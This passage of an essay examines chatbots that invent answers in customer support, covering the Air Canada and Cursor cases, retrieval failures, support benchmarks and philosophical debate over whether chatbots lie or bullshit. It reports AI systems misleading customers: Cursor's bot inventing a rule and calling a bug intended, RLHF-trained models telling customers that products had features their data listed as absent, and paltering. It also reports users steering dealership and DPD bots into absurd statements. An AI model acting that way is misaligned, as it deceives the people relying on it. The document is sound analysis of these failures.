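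Moffatt used the bot nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which makes it less likely that the bot ran on a language model. Companies could already pay for access to language models, so the bot could have used one, but most support bots of the time chose among answers that people had written in advance, and many still do. Inside Retail, an Australian trade publication, reported in March 2026 that most retailers there relied on simple rule-based bots that take customers through menus.

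The reply would suit a bot that gives prewritten answers. It was a tidy paragraph with a link to the right page, and the airline's employee said the company had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Neither detail is conclusive, because a language model can also produce links and a company can also change the model's instructions. But if the text was prewritten, somebody at the airline wrote the 90-day rule or copied it, perhaps from an older policy. The mistake would then be the same kind as an error on an out-of-date web page.

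The most cited example of a chatbot inventing a policy may therefore not be one. The ruling would have been the same for a fixed page, but the doubt matters to anyone using the case as evidence about language models. The Cursor case is much better evidence, because the company itself blamed an AI bot and denied that the rule had ever existed.

### Prices and plugs in 2026

Two Australian chains had trouble with bots that were certainly generative. The supermarket Woolworths had upgraded its shopping assistant, Olive, with Google's Gemini. Inside Retail reports that when testers asked about basic prices, Olive gave unclear or incorrect answers and turned instead to stock checks and pickup fees. Woolworths then adjusted the system.

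Prices may change every week, so the bot has to look them up. Inside Retail doesn't explain whether Olive failed to do this or looked the prices up and misused the results.

The hardware chain Bunnings had to tighten the safeguards on its assistant after it gave step-by-step instructions for replacing the plug on an extension cord, work that unlicensed people can't legally do in Queensland. The instructions may have been sound electrical advice, so this isn't clearly an invented answer. The assistant's error was giving them to someone who wasn't allowed to follow them, and checking each step against a wiring manual would not have caught it.

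These are press accounts of a few conversations, so we can't tell from them how often such bots go wrong. The legal risk doesn't depend only on frequency. Under Australian consumer law, a company may be guilty of misleading conduct if its bot wrongly tells a shopper that she has no right to a refund. The country's consumer regulator warned businesses in 2025 that this applies to AI-generated answers.

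### Why support questions lead to inventions

The facts customers need are often recent, arbitrary and private to one company, so they rarely appear in training text. Cursor's bug, for example, was new when customers asked about it, and a model trained months earlier could not have learned about it.

Customers usually assume that a solution exists, and a support reply is expected to provide one. A customer with a broken login needs the right answer, whereas someone who asks a chatbot to recommend a novel will accept many different answers.

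People tend to look for help on the screen or in the manual before they contact support, so a support bot gets many questions that the company's documents don't cover well. Suppose a bot receives 1,000 questions a week and the documents answer 800 of them. The bot gets 2% of those wrong, which is 16 errors. For the other 200, it invents an answer half the time, which adds 100 errors. Its overall error rate is 11.6%, and 86% of the errors come from questions the documents don't answer.

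A company that tests its bot only on questions from its own help pages might find an error rate of, say, 2% and reasonably think the bot is ready. This mistake is easy to make because help pages are the most convenient source of test questions with known answers.

### Where invention returns despite retrieval

The usual response to missing facts is retrieval, which places company documents in the model's input. A typical system works in five steps:

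1. Staff collect the documents and keep them up to date.
2. A program splits them into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that reflects its subject and wording.
3. When a question arrives, the program turns it into an embedding too and ranks the passages by how similar they are to it.
4. The program puts the top few passages into the model's input, together with the question.
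5. The model generates a reply, which has to apply the passages to this particular customer.

A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

similarity = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the question's embedding, d is the passage's, and the vertical bars stand for the length of each. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers. If the question about the descaling light were (0.8, 0.6) and the kettle's manual, which calls the light a "scale indicator", were (0.3, 0.95), their similarity would be about 0.81. A page on resetting the coffee machine's descaling light, at (0.9, 0.44), would score about 0.98 and rank first. Because the formula measures resemblance, a page about the wrong product can rank above a page about the right one.

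An invented or false answer can return at any of these steps.

| Failure | What happens with the kettle | How the company could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Document missing | No page mentions the light, so the bot suggests a reset | List the questions for which no passage ranks high |
| Document outdated | The page describes last year's kettle, which did have a reset | Compare each page's date with the product's |
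| Document not found | The search returns the page for the coffee machine | Ask questions whose correct page is known |
| Document ignored | The manual is in the input, but the bot still says "five seconds" | Edit a copy of the manual and see whether the answer changes |
| Document misapplied | The bot promises a free repair under a two-year guarantee to someone who bought the kettle three years ago | Compare the answer with the customer's record |

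If a company's web page is outdated, a chatbot that follows it faithfully will give a false answer. The answer will pass a test of whether the bot follows its documents, and a customer who asks for the source will get a real page from the company's website. Only someone who knows the current rule can find the error, so better record-keeping helps far more than a better model.

Misapplied documents are also easy to overlook. The Mondaq article notes that a bot can describe a policy correctly and still apply it incorrectly to a customer. To apply a guarantee, for example, the bot has to compare the policy with the date of purchase. If the date isn't in the input, the bot may answer as if the guarantee were still valid, because most people who ask about a guarantee think that it is.

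Small failure rates add up. If each of the five conditions in the table holds for 95% of questions, and the failures are independent, all five hold for 0.95⁵, or 77%. If each holds for 99%, all five hold for 95%. A failure doesn't always produce a false answer, because the bot may abstain or guess correctly, but a company has to get every step right before it can rely on the reply.

In 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools that used retrieval, some of which their makers had advertised as free of hallucinations. The tools gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between 17% and 33% of the questions. This count included answers that cited real cases that didn't support the claim. The questions were demanding and the models are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to current tools, but they show that access to the right sources isn't enough to prevent these errors.

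### Results on simulated customers

The best-known tests for customer support agents are tau-bench (2024) and its successor, tau2-bench (2025). A language model plays a customer with a goal, such as changing a flight, and the agent has to help by talking to the customer and using tools to look up or change records. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that some tasks require the agent to refuse a request the policy forbids, while others require it to make the right change. In the telecom tasks, the customer also has tools, so the agent may have to guide the customer through fixing a phone.

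Scores have risen quickly. When Yao and colleagues introduced tau-bench in 2024, GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, completed fewer than half of the tasks. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 completed 96.7% of tau2-bench's telecom tasks. The two results come from different sets of tasks, and OpenAI was testing its own model, but the gain is too large to dismiss. The GPT-5 result is also more than a year old.

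Because a high average can hide inconsistency, Yao and colleagues also measured how often an agent succeeds in all of several attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that it correctly handles all eight of eight customers with the same problem is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. GPT-4o succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks.

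According to *MAD-OPD* (2026), each task in these benchmarks gives the agent the policy document along with its tools. The agent can still ignore or misapply the policy, but the benchmarks don't test what happens when a policy is missing, out of date or buried among thousands of other pages. A company whose documents have these problems should expect worse results than the benchmark scores.

The scoring could also miss an invented explanation. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes two checks for the airline and retail tasks: whether the agent gave the customer all the essential information, and whether the records were correct at the end. An agent that rightly refuses a refund but makes up the reason could pass both. The records are correct because nothing in them changed, and the agent could still have given the customer all the essential information. Sam's answer about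 devices didn't change any records either.

Invented answers do more damage when the agent can act on them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) checks separately for such damage on the same benchmark. Its rules flag an agent that refunds more than the customer paid, or credits or charges the wrong amount. They don't penalize an agent for refusing a cancellation that the policy forbids, even if the customer is annoyed.

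The benchmarks also contain mistakes. *MAD-OPD* used a version with more than 75 corrections to the airline and retail tasks. *J-tau* (2026), which introduces a Japanese version, reports that some tasks are still impossible to solve or have no single correct result, and that the usual way of combining scores overestimates some models. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) notes that small ambiguities in a policy can decide whether an agent passes. So a difference of a point or two between leading models means little. The ambiguities are realistic, though, because the staff who write a shop's returns policy seldom anticipate every case.

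### Quoting the source

One remedy is to make the bot quote the passage that supports its answer. A program can then search the documents for those exact words and block the reply if it doesn't find them. This would probably have stopped Cursor's bot, Sam, from giving customers its invented one-device rule, because the rule wouldn't have been in the company's documents.

The check has to come before the customer sees the reply. Air Canada's bot linked to the page with the correct rule, but Moffatt still relied on the bot's answer and lost money, and Rivers found that reliance reasonable. Most people who get a clear answer don't read further, so a link mainly helps the few customers who are already suspicious.

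A bot can also quote accurately from last year's manual or another product's page, or draw a conclusion that the quotation doesn't support. Quoting therefore works well against invented rules but does little to keep the bot from relying on an outdated document or misapplying one.

### Allowing the bot to abstain

Telling a model to admit ignorance doesn't always work, so a company can add a rule outside the model. If no passage is similar enough to the question, the program skips the model and sends a message saying that the bot has no information on this and will pass the question on.

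Suppose the bot gets 1,000 questions a week, and the rule stops 90% of the 200 without a documented answer and, by mistake, 5% of the other 800. The bot then passes 180 + 40 = 220 questions a week to the staff. It invents answers to 10 of the 20 undocumented questions that still get through, and makes about 15 errors on the 760 documented ones. The weekly total falls from 116 errors to about 25.

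Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error would do. The company also has to choose a similarity threshold. The rule works well when the documents contain nothing close to the question, but badly when they contain a misleadingly close match, such as the coffee machine's page, whose score of 0.98 would pass almost any threshold.

### Fixed answers for refunds and rights

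For questions about refunds, guarantees and legal rights, a company can have its lawyers write the answers and let the bot only choose among them, so it can't invent a deadline. Inside Retail calls rule-based bots predictable but limited, and predictability matters a lot when a wrong sentence could break consumer law.

Fixed answers can still be wrong, and Air Canada may be the best example. If its bot was rule-based, the 90-day advice was a fixed answer, and every customer who asked the same thing would have received the same false promise until someone noticed. Fixed answers keep a bot from inventing things, but staff may neglect to check them. That risk is easier to manage, since a person can read fifty prewritten answers every month but not every reply a language model could generate.

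The bot also has to recognize which answer a question calls for. "My kettle died after a week" is about a guarantee, even though it doesn't contain the word. Language models are good at recognizing this, so it often makes sense to use a model to interpret the question and a fixed text to answer it.

Disclaimers are a much weaker kind of fixed text. The Mondaq article argues that a general warning about possible errors may count for little if the company puts its bot inside an official app, gives it access to the customer's account and lets it answer without hedging. A customer who reads "Your payment is due on Friday" under her own name has little reason to remember that warning.

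### Handing the customer to a person

Inside Retail recommends that companies make their chatbots hand customers over to a person when a question involves consumer rights, refunds, safety advice or large sums of money. This rule would have covered the Bunnings question about the plug. Handovers reduce the savings that led companies to install chatbots, which is presumably why many companies make their staff hard to reach.

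A chatbot must first detect when a customer needs a person. In 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau listed three recurring problems with banks' chatbots: inaccurate answers, failure to recognize customer disputes, and poor access to human help. A customer who writes "That transfer was not mine" may be starting a formal process. Under American rules on electronic transfers, even a spoken notice can oblige a bank to investigate if it contains the right details, though whether a message to a chatbot counts depends on the circumstances. If the chatbot replies only with advice about passwords, the bank may miss its deadline to investigate, even if the advice is accurate.

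Human staff can also fail to give the right answer. Moffatt also called Air Canada on the day of the first booking, and an employee gave the approximate price of a bereavement fare. The tribunal had no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule about applying after travel. Staff need the same current documents as the bot and enough time to read them.

In Cursor's case, the staff had no document to consult because the company hadn't yet worked out why customers were being logged out. A person could have written "We don't know yet" and passed the complaints to the developers. Sam instead invented a rule and told customers that the logouts were intended, so they had no reason to report a bug if they believed it.

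## Whether an invented answer is an error, bullshit or a lie

A support worker at Cursor who knew about the login bug but told customers that the logouts were a security feature would have been lying. Cursor's chatbot, Sam, told customers the same thing and misled them just as much, but it is harder to say whether Sam lied, because a lie depends on what the speaker believes and intends. Several other words for invented answers also imply something about the speaker's mind.

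### What each word requires

"Error" is the least demanding word. A false statement is an error whatever produced it, and even a thermometer can be wrong.

On the traditional philosophical account, a person lies by saying something they believe is false, intending the listener to believe it. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt contrasted this with bullshit in his essay "On Bullshit" (1986). A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true. A student who hasn't done the reading and talks in class to sound knowledgeable is bullshitting, even if some of the remarks are right. Frankfurt wrote of the bullshitter, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise." The student pretends to be informing the class while trying to impress it.

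"Confabulation" comes from medicine, where it describes patients who fill gaps in their memory with false details without intending to deceive anyone. A hallucination is a perception without an object, such as the dagger Macbeth sees in front of him.

| Word | What it requires | Does the kettle reply qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A false statement | Yes, because holding the button doesn't work |
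| Lie | A belief that the statement is false, and an intent to deceive | No, because the bot had no information that the kettle lacks a reset |
| Bullshit | Indifference to truth | Disputed |
| Confabulation | A gap in memory, filled without intent to deceive | Partly, although the bot never had the fact to forget |
| Hallucination | A perception without an object | No, because the bot perceives nothing |

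The chatbot didn't lie, whether or not chatbots have minds. Even if chatbots have beliefs, this one had no belief that the instruction was false, because it had no record of the kettle.

Researchers use "hallucination" in a technical sense unrelated to perception. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as confident output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source the model received. The kettle reply doesn't strictly fit this definition either, because it makes sense and the bot had no source, but most researchers would still call it a hallucination.

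### The argument that chatbots produce bullshit

In 2023, Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating. It's Bullshitting* objected that chatbots aren't malfunctioning when they confidently state false facts, since by design they make up plausible responses. The fullest version of this argument is "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024), by the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater. It runs roughly as follows:

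1. An utterance is bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to whether it is true.
2. ChatGPT either has intentions or has none.
3. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths.
4. If it has some, they reflect its design, and its designers built it to produce convincing text rather than accurate text. So in this case, too, it doesn't intend to convey truths.
5. A speaker that doesn't intend to convey truths is indifferent to them.
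6. Therefore ChatGPT's output is bullshit.

Step 5 has a small gap, because a liar also doesn't intend to convey truths but is far from indifferent to them. Hicks and his coauthors fill it by adding that ChatGPT presumably can't care about hiding the truth, since it can't care about anything.

One objection is that by that reasoning a rock would be a bullshitter too. They reply that a rock doesn't produce text, whereas ChatGPT's output looks like claims about the world. They also accept that if writers are right more often than not, true sentences are more likely continuations than false ones. But human bullshitters also mix in some truth, which helps make the result convincing.

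The argument shows at most that invented answers are soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth. Hard bullshit also requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. Humphries explains in *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit* that Frankfurt sometimes seems to mean the soft kind and sometimes the hard kind.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue from ChatGPT's function that it may also produce hard bullshit, though they admit that the argument relies on controversial views about minds. Training selects for programs that imitate human speech, much as breeding selects for useful traits, and some philosophers think such selection can give a system goals. ChatGPT's goal would then be to pass for an ordinary conversation partner, which misrepresents what it is doing.

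In *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, a Scientific American article restating their argument for general readers, they stress that a chatbot is bullshitting even when it says true things. The correct reply "Press the power button" would therefore be as much bullshit as the five-second reset. This fits how a chatbot draws its tokens, but it means a customer can't use the word to tell which of the two replies to distrust.

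### Whether a program can be indifferent

Someone who is indifferent to something could normally have cared about it. Sarah Fisher (2024) points out in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* that the competing definitions of bullshit all assume that bullshitters have mental states. Soft bullshit avoids this assumption because it requires only that a concern for truth be absent, but it therefore also covers things nobody would call bullshit.

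A talking clock, for example, says "It is three o'clock." Its sentences look like claims, but it has no intentions and can't care about the time, so the argument for soft bullshit makes it a bullshitter. The natural reply is that its makers cared about accuracy and built it to track the time. But if the makers' aims count for the clock, they should count for chatbots too, and the argument then depends on what developers train chatbots to do.

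Step 4 describes pretraining well but post-training much less well, because developers also reward correct solutions in mathematics and programming and train chatbots to decline some questions they can't answer. Scientific American mentions only that human trainers judge whether the output is sensible speech.

A defender could reply that a model may produce truths because they earn rewards, without any concern for truth itself. But a quiz contestant who wants only the prize still cares whether her answer is right, since the prize depends on it, and we wouldn't call her a bullshitter. A model trained with a reliable checker resembles this contestant, while one trained with a grader who can't tell a real answer from an invented one is more like a student bluffing about reading he hasn't done.

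Scientific American also says there is little reason to think a chatbot's output is connected to any internal representation. The experiments on familiar names and "known answer" features make that claim hard to defend, although a signal about missing knowledge isn't the same as a regard for truth.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater also argue that if a chatbot were hallucinating, giving it better information should help, and in 2024 they judged that such attempts had largely failed. That judgment no longer holds up well. In the tests with pairs of scientists, models made few or no errors once the prompt contained both profiles. This doesn't refute the claim that chatbots have no regard for truth, since such a system can still be accurate when its input contains the facts, but it does make the claim a poor guide to fixing errors.

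### Measuring indifference in a shopping assistant

Liang and colleagues tried to make Frankfurt's idea measurable. Their main test places a chatbot in an online shop where a customer compares three products and can see only their prices. The chatbot has a table of the products' features, and the customer asks about one feature. For the cheapest product, the researchers varied whether the table listed that feature as present, listed it as absent or left it out, for a total of 3,600 scenarios.

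They compared two small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chatbot to give replies that get high ratings. Here the ratings reflected the customer's immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often each model indicated that the cheapest product had the feature.

| Feature in the chatbot's table | Llama-3-8B before | Llama-3-8B after | Llama-2-7B before | Llama-2-7B after |
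|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Not listed | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

In one scenario a customer wanted a television with an OLED display, and the table didn't list the panel type for two of the three models. Before the extra training, Llama-2-7B replied that this information was missing. Afterwards it replied that these two "could potentially deliver superior picture quality with deeper blacks", which describes what people like about OLED screens but doesn't say whether either model has one.

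The models could have become worse at working out which features a product had. To check this, Liang and colleagues asked each model separately, in multiple-choice form, whether the product had the feature, and treated the probability of the answer as the model's belief, p. They then compared p with the claim the model made to the customer, y, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The Bullshit Index is

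BI = 1 − |r|, where r = [(μ₁ − μ₀) ÷ σ] × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the average belief when the model said "yes" to the customer, μ₀ is the average when it said "no", σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and q is the share of "yes" claims. r is a correlation that ranges from −1 to 1. An index near 0 means that claims depend closely on beliefs, and an index near 1 means that they hardly depend on them.

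Suppose a chatbot describes 100 products, with a belief of 0.9 that the feature is present for the 50 that have it and 0.1 for the 50 that don't. If it says "yes" to the first 50 and "no" to the rest, the correlation r between its beliefs and its answers is 1, and the index is 0. If it also says "yes" to 45 of the products that lack the feature, the mean belief for "yes" answers (μ₁) falls to 0.52, while the mean for "no" answers (μ₀) stays at 0.1. The standard deviation of the beliefs (σ) is 0.4 and the share of "yes" answers (q) is 0.95, so r is about 0.23 and the index is about 0.77.

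After RLHF, the index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the models became less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it. The comparison supports this conclusion if the multiple-choice answers are a fair measure of the information a model has.

### What the index leaves out

A chatbot that reversed every answer would have an r of −1 and an index of 0, which is also the index of a completely honest chatbot. Liang and colleagues use the sign of r to distinguish the two.

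A selective liar is harder to detect. The chatbot in the example above, with its index of 0.77, could be like a salesman who says "yes" out of habit without thinking about whether it is true, or like one who checks the table, sees the feature is missing and says "yes" so that the customer will believe it. Frankfurt would call the first a bullshitter and the second a liar. The index gives both the same score because it measures how closely claims follow beliefs, not why they fail to. It also doesn't measure Frankfurt's other condition, whether a speaker misrepresents what it is up to.

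Liang and colleagues report an index of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, but these high scores are weak evidence of indifference. They calculated the scores only from scenarios in which the product had a known defect, so each model's beliefs may have varied little. If a model's beliefs are nearly the same in every scenario, the correlation can be close to zero even when most of its answers are honest. The printed correlations also don't match the index. They are −0.48 and −0.13, which would give indices of 0.52 and 0.87, so the printed correlations are probably ten times too large.

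The index does capture something important about the shopping models, because the comparison before and after training used the same range of scenarios. But the result concerns two small, old models trained to satisfy customers immediately, so it doesn't show that RLHF has the same effect when graders also check the facts.

The study also looked at paltering, which means using true statements to mislead, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. A fact-checker who tested each sentence separately would miss it. Paltering became more common after the training, and its estimated effect on the study's measure of how well a purchase suited the customer worsened from −0.49 to −0.89. The counts are rough because human raters barely agreed on which replies contained paltering or the study's other forms of bullshit.

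### Whether a chatbot asserts anything

Lying and bullshitting both involve telling somebody something. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that chatbots of the time did not literally do so, and collects three reasons from the philosophy of language:

- Words refer to things through a chain of use that goes back to those things, and a chatbot may not be connected to that chain in the right way.
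- A speaker means something by intending to communicate it, and chatbots have no such intentions.
- Speech gets its meaning from conventions, and only someone who could have done otherwise can follow a convention.

If these arguments are right, the kettle reply is meaningless and the customer is confused to think it tells her anything. Mallory accepts that the reply has no literal meaning but denies that she must be confused. He compares talking to a chatbot with a game of make-believe that people play to learn about the real world. For example, someone who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot is pretending that Italy is a boot to help the listener find Crotone on a map. Similarly, a user can treat a chatbot's output as if a speaker had asserted it, then decide whether to believe it. A user can learn from Siri in this way that the capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou.

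This account fits people who know they are using a program. It fits Sam's customers less well, because the name and tone suggested an employee, and someone who thinks an employee has replied isn't pretending. Mallory allows that some users are deluded, but a support bot with a human name makes delusion much more likely.

For Stone and Stojnić, the five-second instruction is literally wrong. On Mallory's view, it is wrong only within the make-believe. The light stays on in both cases, but the difference matters more for lying. If chatbots only seem to assert things, they can only seem to lie, and only the people who run them could actually be lying.

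### Apologies without remorse

When the customer complains, the kettle bot will probably apologize. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots can't really apologize. In one of their examples, a user tells Microsoft's Copilot that a wrong answer a few days earlier had cost $130. Copilot replies that it is "really sorry to hear that", understands the frustration and will make sure to provide the correct information this time.

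Magnus and colleagues compare a chatbot's apologies with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, the weightiest kind. Smith lists twelve features, including accepting responsibility for the wrong, having the standing to accept blame, feeling regret and committing not to do it again. At the other extreme is a bank's recorded apology to callers on hold. Magnus and colleagues think a chatbot's apology is longer than the recording but carries no more weight, because there is no sorrow or sympathy behind the words.

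Smith's list describes an ideal apology, so falling short of it doesn't show that chatbots can't apologize at all. Magnus and colleagues argue that they can't because apologizing means doing something, such as taking responsibility, and requires attitudes about oneself. A chatbot produces "I" because the word is common in its training text, and repeating other people's first-person sentences doesn't give it such attitudes.

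Pretending that a bot makes assertions may be useful, but pretending that it apologizes is not. If the customer pretends that the bot is asserting something, her attention goes to her kettle, where she can check the claim. If she pretends that it is sorry, she learns nothing about the world outside the chat. Magnus and colleagues allow an exception for a bot that apologized more strongly for worse mistakes and refused to apologize when it had made none, because its apologies would at least carry information.

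Apologies can also contain new inventions. In another of their examples, a user asked a Llama chatbot why it couldn't provide links to its sources. It answered that links might violate copyright or look like endorsements, and apologized for any inconvenience. When the user objected, it withdrew both reasons, apologized again and said that its training data didn't include web addresses. The last apology is more specific and sounds more honest, but the chatbot generated this explanation in the same way as the two it had withdrawn.

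A chatbot's promise to get the next answer right is also weak, because its parameters stay fixed and promising doesn't change them. By contrast, when Cursor's cofounder Michael Truell apologized for the company's bot, Sam, Cursor could issue a refund and start labeling the bot's replies.

### "It is raining, but I don't believe it"

A person who asserts something gives the impression of believing it. The philosopher G. E. Moore showed this in 1942 with the sentence "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did." Both halves could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert them together. The absurdity disappears if someone is only reading the words aloud.

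Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, used Moore's paradox to test whether language models' judgements reflect this link between assertion and belief. They asked 12 models, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 as well as Claude Haiku 5.5, whether a speaker called Robin made sense when saying sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". Overall, the models accepted such sentences more often than plain contradictions and less often than ordinary sentences, as people do.

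The models also responded to the setting. When Robin was reading "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and then added her own comment, they accepted the whole remark more often, by 53 percentage points with reasoning switched on and 40 with it off. Acceptance of ordinary sentences rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

In a second experiment, the researchers described twelve possible situations for Robin and had each model rate how likely she was to say various sentences in each situation. Separately, they gave the model one of her sentences and had it rate how likely each situation was. A model that reasons about speakers should give consistent answers. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. Most of the models indicated that she would say the skywalk was unsafe, and wouldn't say "The skywalk is safe, but I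 don't believe it is." Yet when given that second sentence, many of them rated this situation as a likely explanation.

Only 4 of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting gave fully matching answers, and reasoning increased the most common kind of mismatch in every model family. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku mentioned Moore in their written reasoning in more than 89% of cases. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, so the mismatches are better evidence for this conclusion than the mentions of Moore.

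The experiment shows that a model can recognize the rules of assertion without applying them consistently to a speaker. It doesn't show whether the models' own statements express beliefs, because they were judging Robin's. The kettle bot could also recognize the rules without applying them consistently to itself. "Hold the power button for five seconds, but I have no information about your kettle" sounds almost as odd as Moore's example, and a model trained on ordinary writing will seldom produce it. Once the bot has written the instruction, the usual continuation leaves out the disclaimer.

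### Which word fits which case

Some philosophers would rather drop the psychological words. In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) examine "hallucinating", "confabulating" and "bullshitting" as metaphors that describe a program in terms of a human mind. They argue that none of them helps people understand chatbots' factual mistakes. In the abstract of a later version in the journal *Synthese*, they discuss only "hallucinating" and "bullshitting" and ask what people would lose by giving up such metaphors.

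For the kettle reply, they would lose very little. "Invented answer" is also a mild metaphor, because inventing is something people do, but it mainly means that nothing supports the answer. The psychological words are more useful where they distinguish between causes, because different causes need different fixes.

| Case | Word that fits best | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| The kettle bot has no manual and suggests a reset | Invented answer, or "confabulation" as a loose comparison | Add the manual or let the bot abstain |
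| The manual is in the input and the bot still suggests a reset | Error in using a source | Test whether answers change when the manual does |
| Air Canada's bot gives an outdated refund rule that staff wrote | Ordinary error | Correct the text |
| The shopping assistant, trained to please, implies that a television has an unlisted feature | Bullshit, judged by its behavior | Change what training rewards |
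| A model has information that a claim is false and makes it so that a customer will believe it | Lie, if the model has beliefs and intentions | Find and remove whatever rewards the deception |

Some cases fall between these. In 67.9% of cases where the shopping assistant's table showed that a feature was absent, Llama-3-8B still told customers that the product had it. The model had the correct information, so this comes closer to lying than anything the kettle bot did. But the study doesn't show that the model intended to deceive customers. Training rewarded it for satisfying customers, and it could have learned to give pleasing answers without intending to deceive anyone.

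"Confabulation" suggests filling a gap, which describes some invented answers, because a model's internal activity can differ when it lacks information. It doesn't describe wrong answers that come from a strong but misleading association. Hicks, Humphries and Slater reject the term because it suggests that something exceptional happens when a chatbot is wrong, while in their view the process is the same for true and false answers. That is true of how the model draws tokens, but not always of its internal activity.

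The choice of word can also affect whom people blame. Scientific American objects to "hallucination" on the grounds that treating a chatbot as an agent may shift blame away from its programmers and users. "Bullshit" carries the same risk, since people normally blame a bullshitter for not caring whether what they say is true. If the kettle company said its bot had been hallucinating, or bullshitting, customers might overlook that the company had put the bot online without giving it the manual.

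## How invented answers differ from deliberate misuse

Readers may not be able to tell from the wording whether a false statement is an invented answer or the result of deliberate misuse, which is a person's intentional use of a system to spread falsehood or cause harm. For example, a shop's support bot tells a customer that she can return her kettle within 60 days, when the real limit is 30. That is an invented answer. A seller commits deliberate misuse by asking a chatbot for fifty reviews by happy customers who don't exist. One review reads, "I sent my first kettle back after 50 days and got a full refund." Both texts give readers the same false idea of the refund rule.

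Four questions bring out the difference.

| | Refund rule that a support bot invents | Reviews that a seller orders |
|---|---|---|
| Does any person intend the falsehood or harm? | No | Yes, the seller |
| Does it arise in ordinary use? | Yes, an honest question is enough | No, someone has to ask for false text |
| What would remove it? | The real policy in the bot's input, or a bot that abstains | Refusing such requests, deleting the reviews, penalizing the seller |
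| Who answers for it? | Usually the company that runs the bot | The seller, and sometimes the supplier of the tool |

Reducing invented answers can make deliberate misuse worse. A model that gets more facts right will mislead fewer customers, but it will also write more convincing fake reviews. Training a model to say "I don't know" won't stop a seller from using it to write those reviews, because the seller isn't asking it for a fact.

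A Chinese case shows that suppliers can be at fault too. According to Jiang's *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme* (2026), the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ordered two AI companies to pay a social media platform 100,000 yuan (about $14,700) over mass-produced fake endorsements. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *China's First AI-Generated Fake Review Case Ruled* (2026) adds that the companies ran the writing tools and that the court told them to stop the service. Producing fake endorsements is the ordinary use of a tool built to write them, so the question about ordinary use has to be about honest use, and it can't replace the question about intent.

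### Malfunction and malicious use

Official lists of AI risks also distinguish malfunctions from deliberate misuse. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary, lists the report's three categories: malicious use, in which someone intentionally uses AI to cause harm; malfunctions, in which systems fail or operate outside their intended parameters; and systemic risks, which are broader harms to society. The Australian government's page on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives "provide misleading information" as its example of a malfunction.

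"Malfunction" describes the kettle bot only loosely, since the model inside it was working normally.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide to generative AI from the US standards institute, lists "confabulation" as one of twelve risks. It defines this as confidently stated but false content "by which users may be misled or deceived". The definition covers the effect on users and doesn't require intent. The guide also calls confabulations "a natural result of the way generative models are designed", which describes the kettle bot better than "breakdown" does.

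In a footnote to its guide, NIST suggests grouping confabulation with malfunctions, separately from "misuse by humans". NIST took this grouping partly from a forerunner of the international report, so the agreement between the two schemes is weaker support for the grouping than it seems.

The guide's section on information integrity classifies false content more directly by intent. Misinformation is false content that people produce or spread unintentionally, and confabulations are a source of it. Disinformation requires an "explicit intent to deceive or cause harm to others". The same false sentence can therefore be either one. If the customer posts the 60-day rule on a forum in good faith, she spreads misinformation. If a competitor who knows the real limit copies her post to send the shop angry customers, the competitor spreads disinformation.

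In its footnote, NIST nevertheless classes all of information integrity as misuse, including the unintentional part, though it notes that some risks fall into more than one group. Elsewhere in the guide, NIST says that human misuse may be "adversarial or not". Its term "misuse" can therefore include carelessness as well as deliberate misuse.

### Users who steer a bot

In December 2023 a user steered a California car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a new Chevrolet for one dollar. The next month a customer of the parcel company DPD steered its bot into calling DPD the worst delivery firm in the world.

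In both cases, the users deliberately sought statements they knew were absurd, so the bot deceived neither of them. More documents would not have helped much, because the dealership's bot hardly needed a price list to refuse to sell a car for one dollar. A firm limit on what a bot may agree to would work better. A user who tried to collect the car would also struggle to show that he had reasonably relied on the offer.

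The kettle's owner also pushes her bot towards a false statement when she asks how to reset a light that has no reset. But she doesn't know it has none, which is why she is asking. Deliberate misuse differs in what the user knows and wants, which a company can't always tell from the chat log.

### Carelessness and knowledge

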